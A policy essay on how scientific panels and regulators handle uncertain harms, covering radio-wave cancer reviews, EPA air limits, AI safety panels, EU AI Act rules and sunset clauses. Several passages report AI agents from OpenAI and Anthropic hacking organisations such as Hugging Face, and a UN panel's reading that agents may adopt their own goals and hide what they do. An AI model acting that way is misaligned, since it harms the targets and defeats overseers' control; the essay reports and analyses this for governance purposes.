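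All these classes grade hazard, not risk. IARC's rules forbid working groups from extrapolating from animals to people, or from high doses to lower ones. The terms "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning. An agency that wants to compare p with C/H still has to estimate the risk at real exposures or use someone else's estimate.

### Waiting for the next study

IARC's rules cover almost every part of a review except when to reassess an agent. About every five years an advisory group recommends priorities, and the director and her staff choose among them. The advisers gave radio waves high priority in 2019, but the review never took place. According to *IARC Will Soon Reassess RF Cancer Risk* in Microwave News, the director, Elisabete Weiderpass, later scheduled it for March 2024. She then said that she wanted to see the Japanese and Korean rat studies first. She expected them within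 "two-to-four months", but soon afterwards said they would take "a couple of years".

The rat studies appeared in January 2026. In July, IARC's list of announced meetings ran to October 2027 and covered cannabis smoking, lead and cadmium. IARC usually announces a meeting about a year ahead and publishes the full volume about nine months after the meeting. If in January 2027 it announced a meeting on radio waves, the volume would probably appear in late 2028, 17 years after the first verdict.

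There are good reasons for the delay. Microwave News reports that the advisers considered more than 200 agents in 2024 and gave about a hundred of them high priority, far more than IARC can review in five years. It also makes sense to wait for a replication that is nearly finished. But another study will usually be close to completion, and without a deadline each one can justify another postponement.

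### A deadline and a duty to answer

Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent committee of seven. The committee must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air-pollution agency. EPA staff publish a plan for the review, then an assessment of the science that grades each suspected effect on a five-step scale from "causal" to "not likely to be causal". Next, they estimate the risk at the levels people breathe, which IARC doesn't do, and set out the options for a limit.

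The EPA often misses its review deadline. It finished reviews of fine particles, soot and dust small enough to reach deep into the lungs, in 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, and it left its 1978 limit on lead in air unchanged for 30 years. But because the EPA has a legal duty to meet the deadline, outsiders can ask a court to enforce it, which they can't do with IARC. A Missouri environmental group sued over the lead limit and won a court order in 2005, and in 2008 the EPA cut the limit by 90%.

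The law also requires the EPA to explain any important difference between a limit it proposes and the committee's advice. In 2006 the agency kept a limit of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, although the committee had recommended 13 or 14. The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back in 2009 because the explanation was inadequate. For ozone, the committee unanimously advised a limit of at most 70 parts per billion, and the EPA chose 75. The court upheld that choice in 2013, partly because the committee had never made clear whether its advice rested on science or on a view about how cautious to be. Advisers who want an agency to answer them should therefore separate their scientific findings from their views on how cautious to be.

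None of this prevents a government from changing the advisers. In 2018 the EPA dismissed a panel of specialists that was advising the committee on fine particles. The committee said it lacked the necessary expertise and asked for the panel back. Former panel members met on their own in 2019 and recommended a limit between 8 and 10 micrograms, but the EPA kept the existing limit of 12. The next administration dismissed the whole committee in 2021 and appointed a new one. Most of the new members also recommended 8 to 10, while a minority preferred 10 to 11. The EPA chose 9 in 2024. A third administration removed the committee's members in January 2025, and that November it asked a court to strike down the limit of 9.

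The studies improved over those years, but not enough to explain such swings. A deadline and a duty to respond do little to protect a review if each new administration can replace the reviewers. Staggered terms that end on fixed dates, with removal only for misconduct, would protect it better.

### A hand-picked panel

In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers known for doubting mainstream conclusions about climate change and asked them to review the science. They met in private and wrote a draft in about two months. The Energy Department published the report in July, on the day the EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The EPA cited the report in support of the repeal.

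The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. This 1972 law requires groups that advise the US government to have a fairly balanced membership, hold public meetings and provide access to their documents. Wright dissolved the group in September. In January 2026 Judge William Young, of the federal court in Massachusetts, ruled that the department had broken the law. The department had not denied that it failed to hold open meetings or assemble a balanced group.

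Young ruled on how Wright had formed the group, not on the science. The panel could still be right despite being chosen unlawfully, and its members were qualified scientists and economists. But a reader can't tell whether their conclusions came from the evidence or from the selection. If 5% of experts doubt a finding, five experts drawn at random would all doubt it about once in three million draws, so a reader can learn something from the panel's agreement about how Wright picked its members, but very little about the finding.

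The speed was less of a problem. The US National Academies, a private body that advises the government on science, announced their own review in August 2025 and published it six weeks later. They named the committee in advance, invited public comments and had outside reviewers check the draft. The committee concluded that the evidence for the 2009 finding had grown stronger. The committee could work so fast because climate scientists had already assessed most of the research several times, which is seldom true of AI research. When the EPA repealed the finding in February 2026, it relied mainly on a legal argument rather than on the hand-picked group's science.

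The 1972 law would also apply if the US health department assembled a group of outsiders to advise it on radio waves, but it doesn't apply when a department asks its own staff.

### One person's final say

The *International AI Safety Report* gives its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a great deal of power. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), written for the first edition, the chair appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and wording, while the government-nominated panel only gives advice. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final draft can have their views added in a footnote or appendix. In the interim report of May 2024, Ireland's nominee objected that the language could make humanity's future look bleak whatever anyone did.

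A single decision-maker helps the report come out quickly. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in between. Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the organisations that reviewed drafts, although the writers decided which comments to accept. Having a single decision-maker also risks making the report reflect one person's judgement. Bengio has often warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and a chair who thought those fears exaggerated might have picked other writers.

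### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a 40-member panel to summarise research on AI's benefits and risks once a year, without recommending policies. Members serve for three years, must disclose conflicts of interest and can't work for the UN. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Secretary-General Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that he drew up the list of members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them. The United States objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN chose them, the Inquirer reports, and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. The second objection is misplaced because the panel has no authority over anyone.

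The resolution that founded the UN's AI panel left out most of the procedure. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed rules, so the panel's leaders have to write them. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. IARC would probably treat such people as invited specialists.

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five months after its appointment, and warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's abilities. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the report in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They complain that it presents a broad consensus and says only that "no member endorses every point", without explaining which points members disputed. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network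 Fund) but doesn't give the amounts or declare members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. Dignum sat on the UN body that had recommended creating the panel, so she isn't a hostile critic.

They also point out that the report warns against relying on developers' tests of their own systems and then relies heavily on such tests. IARC accepts a company's unpublished study only if the company makes enough of it public for outsiders to judge its quality and check whether the company left out unwelcome results. An AI panel that applied this rule strictly would have little evidence to review, but it could instead mark each finding that nobody outside the company had been able to check.

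The panel produced its second publication much faster. On 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, it released a short brief on the incident. The announcement of the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two readings of the hack. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The panel declines to predict a severe loss of control, but also refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety. This careful position fits awkwardly with the announcement's claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and readers can't tell how many of the 40 members would have chosen those words.

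### The EU's alert

The EU's panel has the closest link to a regulator. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars its members from having a job with an AI provider, or a contract that could affect their independence. The Commission must publish each member's declaration of interests. At least four-fifths of members must be nationals of an EU country or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The Commission appoints the panel and helps run its secretariat, so members depend on the institution they are meant to alert.

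If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, a simple majority of members can send the Commission a *qualified alert*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and request safety measures. A third of the members can also ask the Commission's AI Office to request information from a developer, but the office may refuse. Under the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but doesn't have to. If the Commission had to publish its reasons within a month whenever it took no action, the panel would have something like the air-quality committee's standing.

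The Commission appointed the panel late. According to Bertuzzi (2025), the Commission planned in July 2025 to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its own enforcement powers began in August 2026. It didn't appoint the 60 members until 1 June 2026, when ten of those twelve months had passed. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, almost three months after the Hugging Face hack. The Commission doesn't mention an alert in its short account of that meeting.

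The three AI bodies also share people. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's. At least ten of the EU panel's members helped write, advised on or reviewed the report's 2026 edition. Experts on advanced AI are scarce, so some overlap is unavoidable. But when all three bodies call a danger serious, officials shouldn't count that as three independent opinions, for the same reason that agreement with ICNIRP counts for less when its members sit on the other committees.

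### Does it help to fix the method in advance?

In a *registered protocol*, researchers publish their questions and methods before they see the results, which makes their plans harder to change afterwards. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large American trials of treatments for heart disease. They found a significant benefit in 17 of 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of 25 published after that year, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other changes around the same time may explain part of the drop. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of papers whose plans a journal had accepted before the results came in. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for the second kind of paper, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

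Both findings concern single studies, and there is much less evidence that protocols improve reviews. The WHO's reviews of radio waves had protocols, but critics still rejected the results. A protocol did at least let readers see that Mevissen's team had abandoned its plan to combine the animal studies statistically.

Following a protocol takes a long time. Rohit Borah and colleagues found that registered systematic reviews in medicine took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication. AISI estimates that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would grow almost tenfold during an average review. A panel could save most of this time by setting one method for each kind of harm, such as help with biological weapons, and reusing it for every new model.

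### Can rivals work together?

In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents in a scientific dispute design a study together and agree in advance what each result would mean. This can work quickly when the data already exist. Daniel Kahneman had reported that happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had reported that it keeps rising. They reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers and agreed in 2023 that happiness levels off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people.

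New experiments are harder. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on a set of tests, and a neutral team ran them on 256 people. The results, published in 2025 after about seven years of work, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side abandoned its theory.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this for AI. It brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical, and had them spend weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. At the end, the worried group still put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but they expected one of the best they found to close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates.

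Adversarial collaboration seems to work best on narrow questions about data. It would have suited the repeat of the American rat study. If Ronald Melnick and the study's critics had agreed on the doses and group sizes beforehand, neither side could easily have blamed the design afterwards. A similar agreement before the next trial of AI and laboratory skills might add a few months, but it could prevent a longer argument about what the result meant.

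### Recording dissent and testing experts

Publishing minority opinions takes almost no time. When IARC classified radio waves in 2011, it reported that a few members considered the human evidence inadequate, because the case-control studies were inconsistent and brain cancer rates had not risen with phone use. Officials who read only the classification would have missed the point about brain cancer rates, which later data from cancer registries strengthened.

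There is little direct evidence that publishing dissent leads to better decisions, and it can reduce trust. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on how people react to scientific uncertainty. Reports that experts disagreed tended to make people trust the science less, while giving a margin of error generally did not. A lobbyist can also quote one dissenter as though half the panel agreed. IARC's preamble deals with this by letting the group say how much support each view had. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed notes of dissent for the UN panel too. It also proposed letting an advisory council change the wording by a two-thirds vote to encourage political support, but this could let politics back into the findings.

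In *structured expert elicitation*, experts give numerical estimates instead of holding a discussion. In Roger Cooke's method, each expert gives a range for the disputed quantity and for a set of test questions whose answers the organisers know. Experts whose ranges fit the known answers count for more in the combined estimate. Abigail Colson and Cooke checked 33 such exercises by holding back some of the test questions. In 26 of them, weighting experts by performance predicted the held-back answers better than weighting them equally.

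The method usually takes weeks or a few months, and it would suit AI better than most subjects because questions such as how well the next model will do on a hacking test have answers within months. Organisers can therefore keep checking who is accurate. Reputation is a poor guide to accuracy, since the virologists made the least accurate forecasts about novices in the laboratory. But skill at short-term questions may not carry over to predicting a disaster that has never happened, and nobody can test in time whether it does.

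### How often is often enough?

The record on air quality suggests that fixed review dates help even when agencies miss them, because a court can then order the review to begin. Five years between reviews would be far too long for AI. Even the yearly *International AI Safety Report* was out of date on cyberattacks within ten months. But shorter intervals can make reviews less rigorous. Oweke notes that the UN panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Experts who are always writing also have less time to check their work.

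A panel could combine a yearly review with a short brief whenever an event specified in advance occurs, such as an AI system attacking an outsider or passing a test that earlier models had failed. The brief should be labelled provisional, state how many members support each finding, and lapse unless the next full review confirms it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already writes both kinds of report, and says its next annual report is due in time for a meeting in May 2027. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during its session starting that September, which gives governments a chance to add the missing rules on method, interests and dissent.

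## Which restrictions fit a harm that is not yet proven?

Even a careful review may show only that a harm is possible. Officials then have to choose a form of restriction. The main forms differ in what triggers them, who bears the burden of proof, and how they end.

| Form | Trigger | Burden of proof | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary limit | Signs of harm below the ordinary limit | The operator shows that it meets the limit; nobody has to prove harm | The government changes the number |
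| Proof before sale | A company wants to sell something | The company supplies the safety data | The company gets permission, sometimes only until a review |
| Proxy trigger | The product crosses a measurable line | The company argues that its product is an exception | The regulator accepts the argument or moves the line |
| Safeguard under uncertainty | A company can't rule out a danger | The company has to satisfy itself | The company decides that the danger is absent |
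| Provisional rule | Any of the above | Whoever wants to keep the rule | A set date arrives |

### Stricter limits for masts

Switzerland and Italy both set limits for phone masts far below ICNIRP's. Engineers check masts by measuring the electric field in volts per metre (V/m). Swiss law applies ICNIRP's values, 36 to 61 V/m depending on frequency, wherever people can go. Since 2000 it has also limited each installation to 4 to 6 V/m in places where people regularly spend time. The Swiss government justifies the second limit by "well supported observations from research" that there could be effects other than heating.

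The Swiss ordinance requires operators to cut emissions as far as is technically and operationally possible and economically acceptable, according to Trabold (2025), in *EMF authorisation process in Switzerland*. The limit therefore reflects what operators could achieve at an acceptable cost, not a dose at which anyone had found harm, so a reassuring study wouldn't show how far to raise it. It also covers only fixed installations. A phone held to the ear usually exposes its user far more than a mast does, and phones transmit at higher power where coverage is poor, so a rule that results in fewer masts could increase some people's exposure.

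The Swiss parliament's upper house narrowly refused to relax the limits on mobile antenna radiation in 2016 and 2018. The government then changed how operators calculate whether an antenna complies. Adaptive antennas aim a beam at each user instead of radiating evenly. Since January 2022, the largest of them have been allowed to transmit at up to ten times their permitted power for short periods, as long as their average over six minutes stays within the permitted level.

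From 2003, Italy limited the field from masts to 6 V/m in homes and other places where people spend at least four hours a day. Microwave News notes that this is about ten times stricter than ICNIRP's 61 V/m in field strength but about a hundred times stricter in power, because power rises with the square of the field. A law of December 2023 gave the government 120 days to revise the limits and set a "provisional" limit of 15 V/m if it didn't. The government missed the deadline, and the 15 V/m limit took effect on 29 April 2024. Masts may now produce just over six times as much power at a given spot, which is still about 6% of what ICNIRP allows.

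To justify the higher limit, the Italian ministry said that 62% of existing urban sites could not be upgraded to 5G under the old one, and that raising it would improve coverage and mean fewer new masts, according to L'Indipendente's *Il governo Meloni innalza i limiti ammessi di elettrosmog tra le proteste* (2023). A consumer group in South Tyrol called the change a gift to operators hidden in a competition law (Verbraucherzentrale Südtirol, *Erhöhung der Grenzwerte für die 5G-Anlagen*, 2024). The provisional limit has no end date, and there is pressure to raise it. In a commissioned opinion, *Innalzare i limiti di esposizione ai campi elettromagnetici*, Pasquino (2026) examines whether Italy needs to go above 15 V/m.

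Both countries relaxed their rules on masts because a new generation of equipment had made the rules expensive, not because scientists had found masts safe. This happened because neither country had said what evidence would justify a change. A government that adopts a precautionary limit for AI, such as a cap on how long a companion chatbot may talk to a child, could avoid this by naming in advance the studies that would lead it to loosen or tighten the limit.

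### Proof before sale

Under the "no data, no market" rule in REACH, the EU's chemicals law, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must first register it and supply safety data. Larger quantities require more tests. For listed substances of very high concern, the company also needs an authorisation, which comes with a review date. To get one, it must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. But registration doesn't mean a substance has been found safe, and the EU's chemicals agency examines only some of the files in detail. To restrict a substance that doesn't need authorisation, officials must still show that it poses an unacceptable risk.

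The original US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put more of the burden of proof on the regulator. Companies had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical but did not have to test it first, and roughly 60,000 existing chemicals stayed on the market. To ban a chemical, the EPA had to show an "unreasonable risk" and choose the "least burdensome" rule that would deal with it. A lack of test data therefore counted against the EPA, whereas in Europe it would count against the company.

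The Toxic Substances Control Act failed even where the evidence was strong. Asbestos causes cancer, and nobody in the case seriously disputed it. The EPA began work in 1979, had a panel review more than 100 studies, and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It expected the ban to save 148 to 202 lives, depending on how it valued future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The Fifth Circuit ruled against the agency in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

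The judges objected mainly that the EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation. They said it should have started with the mildest option, such as a warning label, and moved on to stricter ones, calculating the costs and benefits of each. A ban therefore needed more proof than a milder rule. The EPA had also declined to assess the substitutes for asbestos, although some were known carcinogens. It had counted only the lives saved by the year 2000, then cited later ones as an unquantified benefit. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each.

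Some of this was sound advice, because an agency that ignores the dangers of a substitute may do more harm than good, as Sunstein warned about precaution in general. Nakayama (1992) defended the ruling as a check on wasteful regulation. But the combined demands were very hard to meet, because the EPA had to work out the effects of every milder rule before it could ban a proven carcinogen. According to Rothschild (2024), the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the old act after 1991.

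Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned ongoing uses of chrysotile, the one type of asbestos still imported. *Asbestos at Fifth Circuit* (2026) reports that the new ban is before the same court.

Requiring proof of safety before sale works for chemicals because laboratories have standard tests that regulators accept. No test can yet show that a chatbot won't deepen someone's delusions over months of conversation, so a government that required such proof before release would have to ban every chatbot or accept weak evidence. The requirement suits AI harms for which a convincing test exists or could be built within a reasonable time.

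### A line drawn in computing power

A regulator can use a proxy that is easier to measure than danger itself. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) reserves this category for the most advanced models. A developer can estimate the number of calculations before training starts, long before anyone can test the finished model.

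The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the company try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the arguments fall short, the model keeps its systemic-risk status, so a lack of evidence counts against the company.

The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption doesn't cover, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It has to apply a list of published criteria when it does so. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that, if it has new reasons. The law doesn't give this repeated right to a company whose model is covered by the presumption.

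Such a crude trigger is easier to accept because the duties it brings are fairly mild. A false alarm would be much harder to defend if it led to a ban.

Missed harms are the bigger problem, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Suppose the calculations needed for a given ability halve every year. After three years, a company could match a model that had just crossed the threshold with an eighth of the calculations, and the presumption would not apply to the company's model. *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when changes in technology make that necessary, but sets no date. As hardware gets cheaper, more models that are no longer among the most advanced will also cross the threshold if it stays the same.

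### When a company can't rule a danger out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy required these protections unless it could show that a model was well below a danger threshold. Automated filters blocked a narrow class of requests, and more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft. Anthropic said the filters might block some legitimate questions, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded the model was below the threshold.

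Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge but those tests can't show that the danger is high. The company helped pay for longer laboratory studies, but more powerful models were available by the time these ended. Anthropic has kept its protections on. Provisional safeguards can be expected to stay in place when the evidence never settles, but this matters less here because Anthropic considers the burden reasonable.

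OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated its new agent as having "High" biological capability without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*). According to Fortune (2025), the agent refused suspect requests, and other systems flagged possible misuse for expert review.

By September 2026 OpenAI had much stronger evidence about a different danger. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the company's first "Critical" rating for cyberattacks. The GPT-6 Astra model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and its release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, then judged them sufficient. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra itself refused 91.5% of forbidden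 requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. Other filters are supposed to catch the rest.

The obvious objection is that these companies judge themselves. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis of the policy that Anthropic revised in February 2026, argues that the company "will effectively be grading its own homework" because it sets its goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review of its risk reports is required only in narrow circumstances. AISI has since said that its test results support the "Critical" rating for Astra. But it ran the test with the safeguards off, so the results can't confirm OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards are good enough.

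A company can also rewrite the trigger. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next level of protection, ASL-4, before it released a model that needed ASL-3. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. The 2026 revision dropped the implied promise to pause development if the company could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They still view the revision fairly positively, because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the company kept all its existing protections. The old promise had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

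Anthropic withdrew the promise that might have let competitors overtake it, but kept the precautions it could afford. This fits the basic threshold formula. A company bears the whole cost of its precautions but only part of the harm from a disaster, so it will require a higher probability of disaster before it acts than society should. Voluntary safeguards are therefore most believable when they cost the company little. A law could require expensive safeguards until an independent tester agrees that the model doesn't need them.

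### Rules that expire

A provisional rule can have a *sunset clause*, which ends it on a set date unless legislators renew it, or a *review clause*, which requires officials to look at it again but leaves it in force if they do nothing. The choice determines whether the burden falls on those who want to keep the rule or those who want to change it.

A provisional rule beats waiting only if it is very likely to be repealed after a reassuring study, and the case of saccharin shows how slow repeal can be. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener because rats given it had developed cancer. Congress blocked the ban for 18 months so that scientists could study the question, and required a warning label in the meantime. It then kept extending the arrangement, and did not repeal the label until December 2000, about 23 years later.

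Reviews can also lead to stricter rules. In 2013 the EU restricted three insecticides suspected of harming bees and promised to start reviewing the new science within two years. Its food safety agency did not finish that review until 2018, but it confirmed the danger, and the EU then banned all outdoor use.

Legislators often treat expiry dates as a formality. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire in 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent and renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. About three dozen US states passed general sunset laws for their agencies between 1976 and 1981, but roughly a dozen had repealed or suspended them by 1990, partly because the reviews took so much work. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that legally required reviews of existing rules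 most often led to no change. Agencies made changes more often after voluntary reviews.

These cases don't show how often provisional rules end, and people tend to remember the unusual ones. But the saccharin and insecticide reviews could draw on new evidence, because scientists were running studies relevant to the rules. An expiry date for an AI rule is more likely to lead to a real decision if the law also funds the study, specifies what result would end the rule, and limits the number of renewals.

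### Europe's new powers and its postponed duties

Some of the EU's AI rules have been postponed, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, and in serious cases have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It can also fine the company. The office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Fifth Circuit wanted the EPA to escalate in a similar way, but the AI Office doesn't have to prove that every milder measure would fail before it uses a stronger one.

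The office's first challenge was the hacks by OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents over the summer. An association of small technology firms complained that Europe's response had been "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the hacks had hit any organisation based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. Lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests.

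The AI Office may also be too small. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030.

The postponed rules cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Companies will have to manage the risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and assess each system before they sell it, so the rules are a form of proof before sale. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved most of the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved the package in June by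 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The main argument for delay is that the technical standards were late. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following them, and the national bodies that would check the work were late too. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this made the burden heavier than expected. A company that guessed at the requirements might have had to redesign its system a year later. The Commission also wanted to make European business more competitive.

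Opponents answer that job applicants and borrowers must wait another 16 months for the protection, and that companies that prepared on time gain nothing from doing so. When the Commission proposed the wider package in November 2025, more than 100 campaign groups attacked it as a historic retreat on digital rights. The Omnibus also postponed employers' duty to tell applicants that a high-risk system helped to assess them. The argument for the delay doesn't justify this, because employers don't need a technical standard to tell them.

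Waiting for standards should give companies a better idea of how to comply by 2027, but it won't by itself produce evidence of how often hiring software treats people unfairly. The EU could have required companies to collect that evidence in the meantime.

The Omnibus improved on the first proposal in one way, by fixing the start dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. Fixed dates rule out an earlier start, but they also prevent the industry-heavy standards committee from delaying it by working slowly. From 2 December 2026, the same package bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. That harm was already plain, so waiting would have gained little.

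### Choosing a form for two AI harms

The first example is a hypothetical harm that people can recover from. A new memory feature might make adults who use a companion chatbot heavily feel lonelier, but the effect would fade within months if the company removed the feature. The chance that the harm is real is 20%. Restricting the feature would lose 1 unit of benefit a year and, if the harm is real, prevent 3 units of harm a year, so the threshold for restricting it is a 33% chance of harm. Over ten years, a permanent restriction would lose 4 units on average. Studying the feature for a year and then restricting it only if the harm is real would gain 3.6 units on average. Restricting it during the study as well would reduce that gain to 3.2.

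The best fit is to allow the feature but require the company to give it to a randomly chosen half of its users first. Before the study starts, the regulator states how large an increase in loneliness would trigger a restriction. Any restriction would lapse after two years unless the regulator renewed it with new evidence. The company has to supply the data, and the regulator has to show that the increase occurred. This approach assumes that the study is decisive and that the harm fades. If some affected users might kill themselves, the harm is no longer reversible and the figures don't apply.

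Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that might help people make biological weapons. Anyone could copy the weights and remove the safeguards, and no regulator could recall the copies. Forecasters were asked about a hypothetical trial in which a model helped novices, and their answers implied an extra expected loss of about $4 billion a year. Assume there is a 5% chance that this model helps novices as much, and that a one-year laboratory trial would show whether it does. Assume also that publishing the weights brings benefits of $1 billion a year, while selling access through the company's own servers brings $500 million.

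| Policy | Average net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 |
| Publish now | $8 billion |
| Test for a year, then publish only if the result is reassuring | $8.55 billion |
| Sell access during the test, then publish only if the result is reassuring | $8.85 billion |

Publishing now would probably do no harm and is far better than a permanent ban, but it is worse than waiting. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the loss from publishing continues for all ten years, while a company selling access could stop after one. The table's figures don't include any harm that the company's safeguards might prevent during that year. The best fit is therefore to require the developer to prove the model is safe before publishing it, and to keep safeguards on the version it sells. A computing threshold could decide which models need the trial. Published weights don't change, so the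 result would stay current longer than a test of a product that the company keeps replacing, though people could still retrain the model.

The ranking depends on the assumptions. If the chance of serious help is below about 2%, publishing now is better. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, holding this one back prevents little. If the trial takes three years instead of one, selling access and waiting yields only $7.55 billion, less than publishing now. A regulator that demands such a trial therefore needs to set a deadline for it, though a regulator especially averse to ruinous losses might reasonably accept a longer wait.

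## Should a national standard override stricter local rules?

In a federal country, a state or city may look at the same uncertain evidence as the national government and want a stricter rule. Whether it can enforce one depends on whether national law *preempts*, or overrides, its own. National law has preempted American towns' rules on radio waves for 30 years, and Congress is now considering how far to preempt state laws on AI.

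### What the Telecommunications Act did

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress ordered the FCC to set rules on radio emissions and barred states and cities from refusing a phone mast because of its emissions if the mast meets those rules. Local governments kept most of their other planning powers. They can refuse a mast because of its height, position or appearance, but they must give written reasons backed by substantial evidence, and they can't discriminate unreasonably between carriers or effectively prohibit service.

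The bar on local refusals depends only on whether a mast meets the FCC's limits, and the Act doesn't require the FCC to keep those limits up to date. The D.C. Circuit's 2021 ruling left the limits, and therefore the bar, in force. A council has no more power to impose a lower limit today than it had in the 1990s.

### Health fears argued as planning objections

A council that openly refuses a mast because residents fear radiation will probably lose in court. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled against Loudoun County, Virginia, partly because the county had included radio emissions among its reasons. A refusal based on how the mast would affect the view has a better chance, so residents worried about radiation have a strong reason to talk about the view.

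Nobody knows how often they do this, because people who hide a reason don't record it. But the FCC's *Build America* (2025), a proposal to limit local control further, describes towns that set minimum distances or pole heights to reduce people's exposure. Others make carriers pay for random emissions tests. Keene in New Hampshire, Easton in Connecticut and Hawaii County adopted temporary bans on 5G. Farragut, Tennessee, asked the state and federal governments to halt 5G until the FCC had studied its health risks.

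Disguising a fear of emissions as some other objection leads to poor decisions even if the fear is justified. Making a mast look like a pine tree doesn't reduce its emissions. A minimum distance may not help much either, because antennas send most of their power outwards, so exposure at ground level is often highest some way from the mast. A council that could discuss exposure openly might ask the carrier to measure it or to point the antennas elsewhere.

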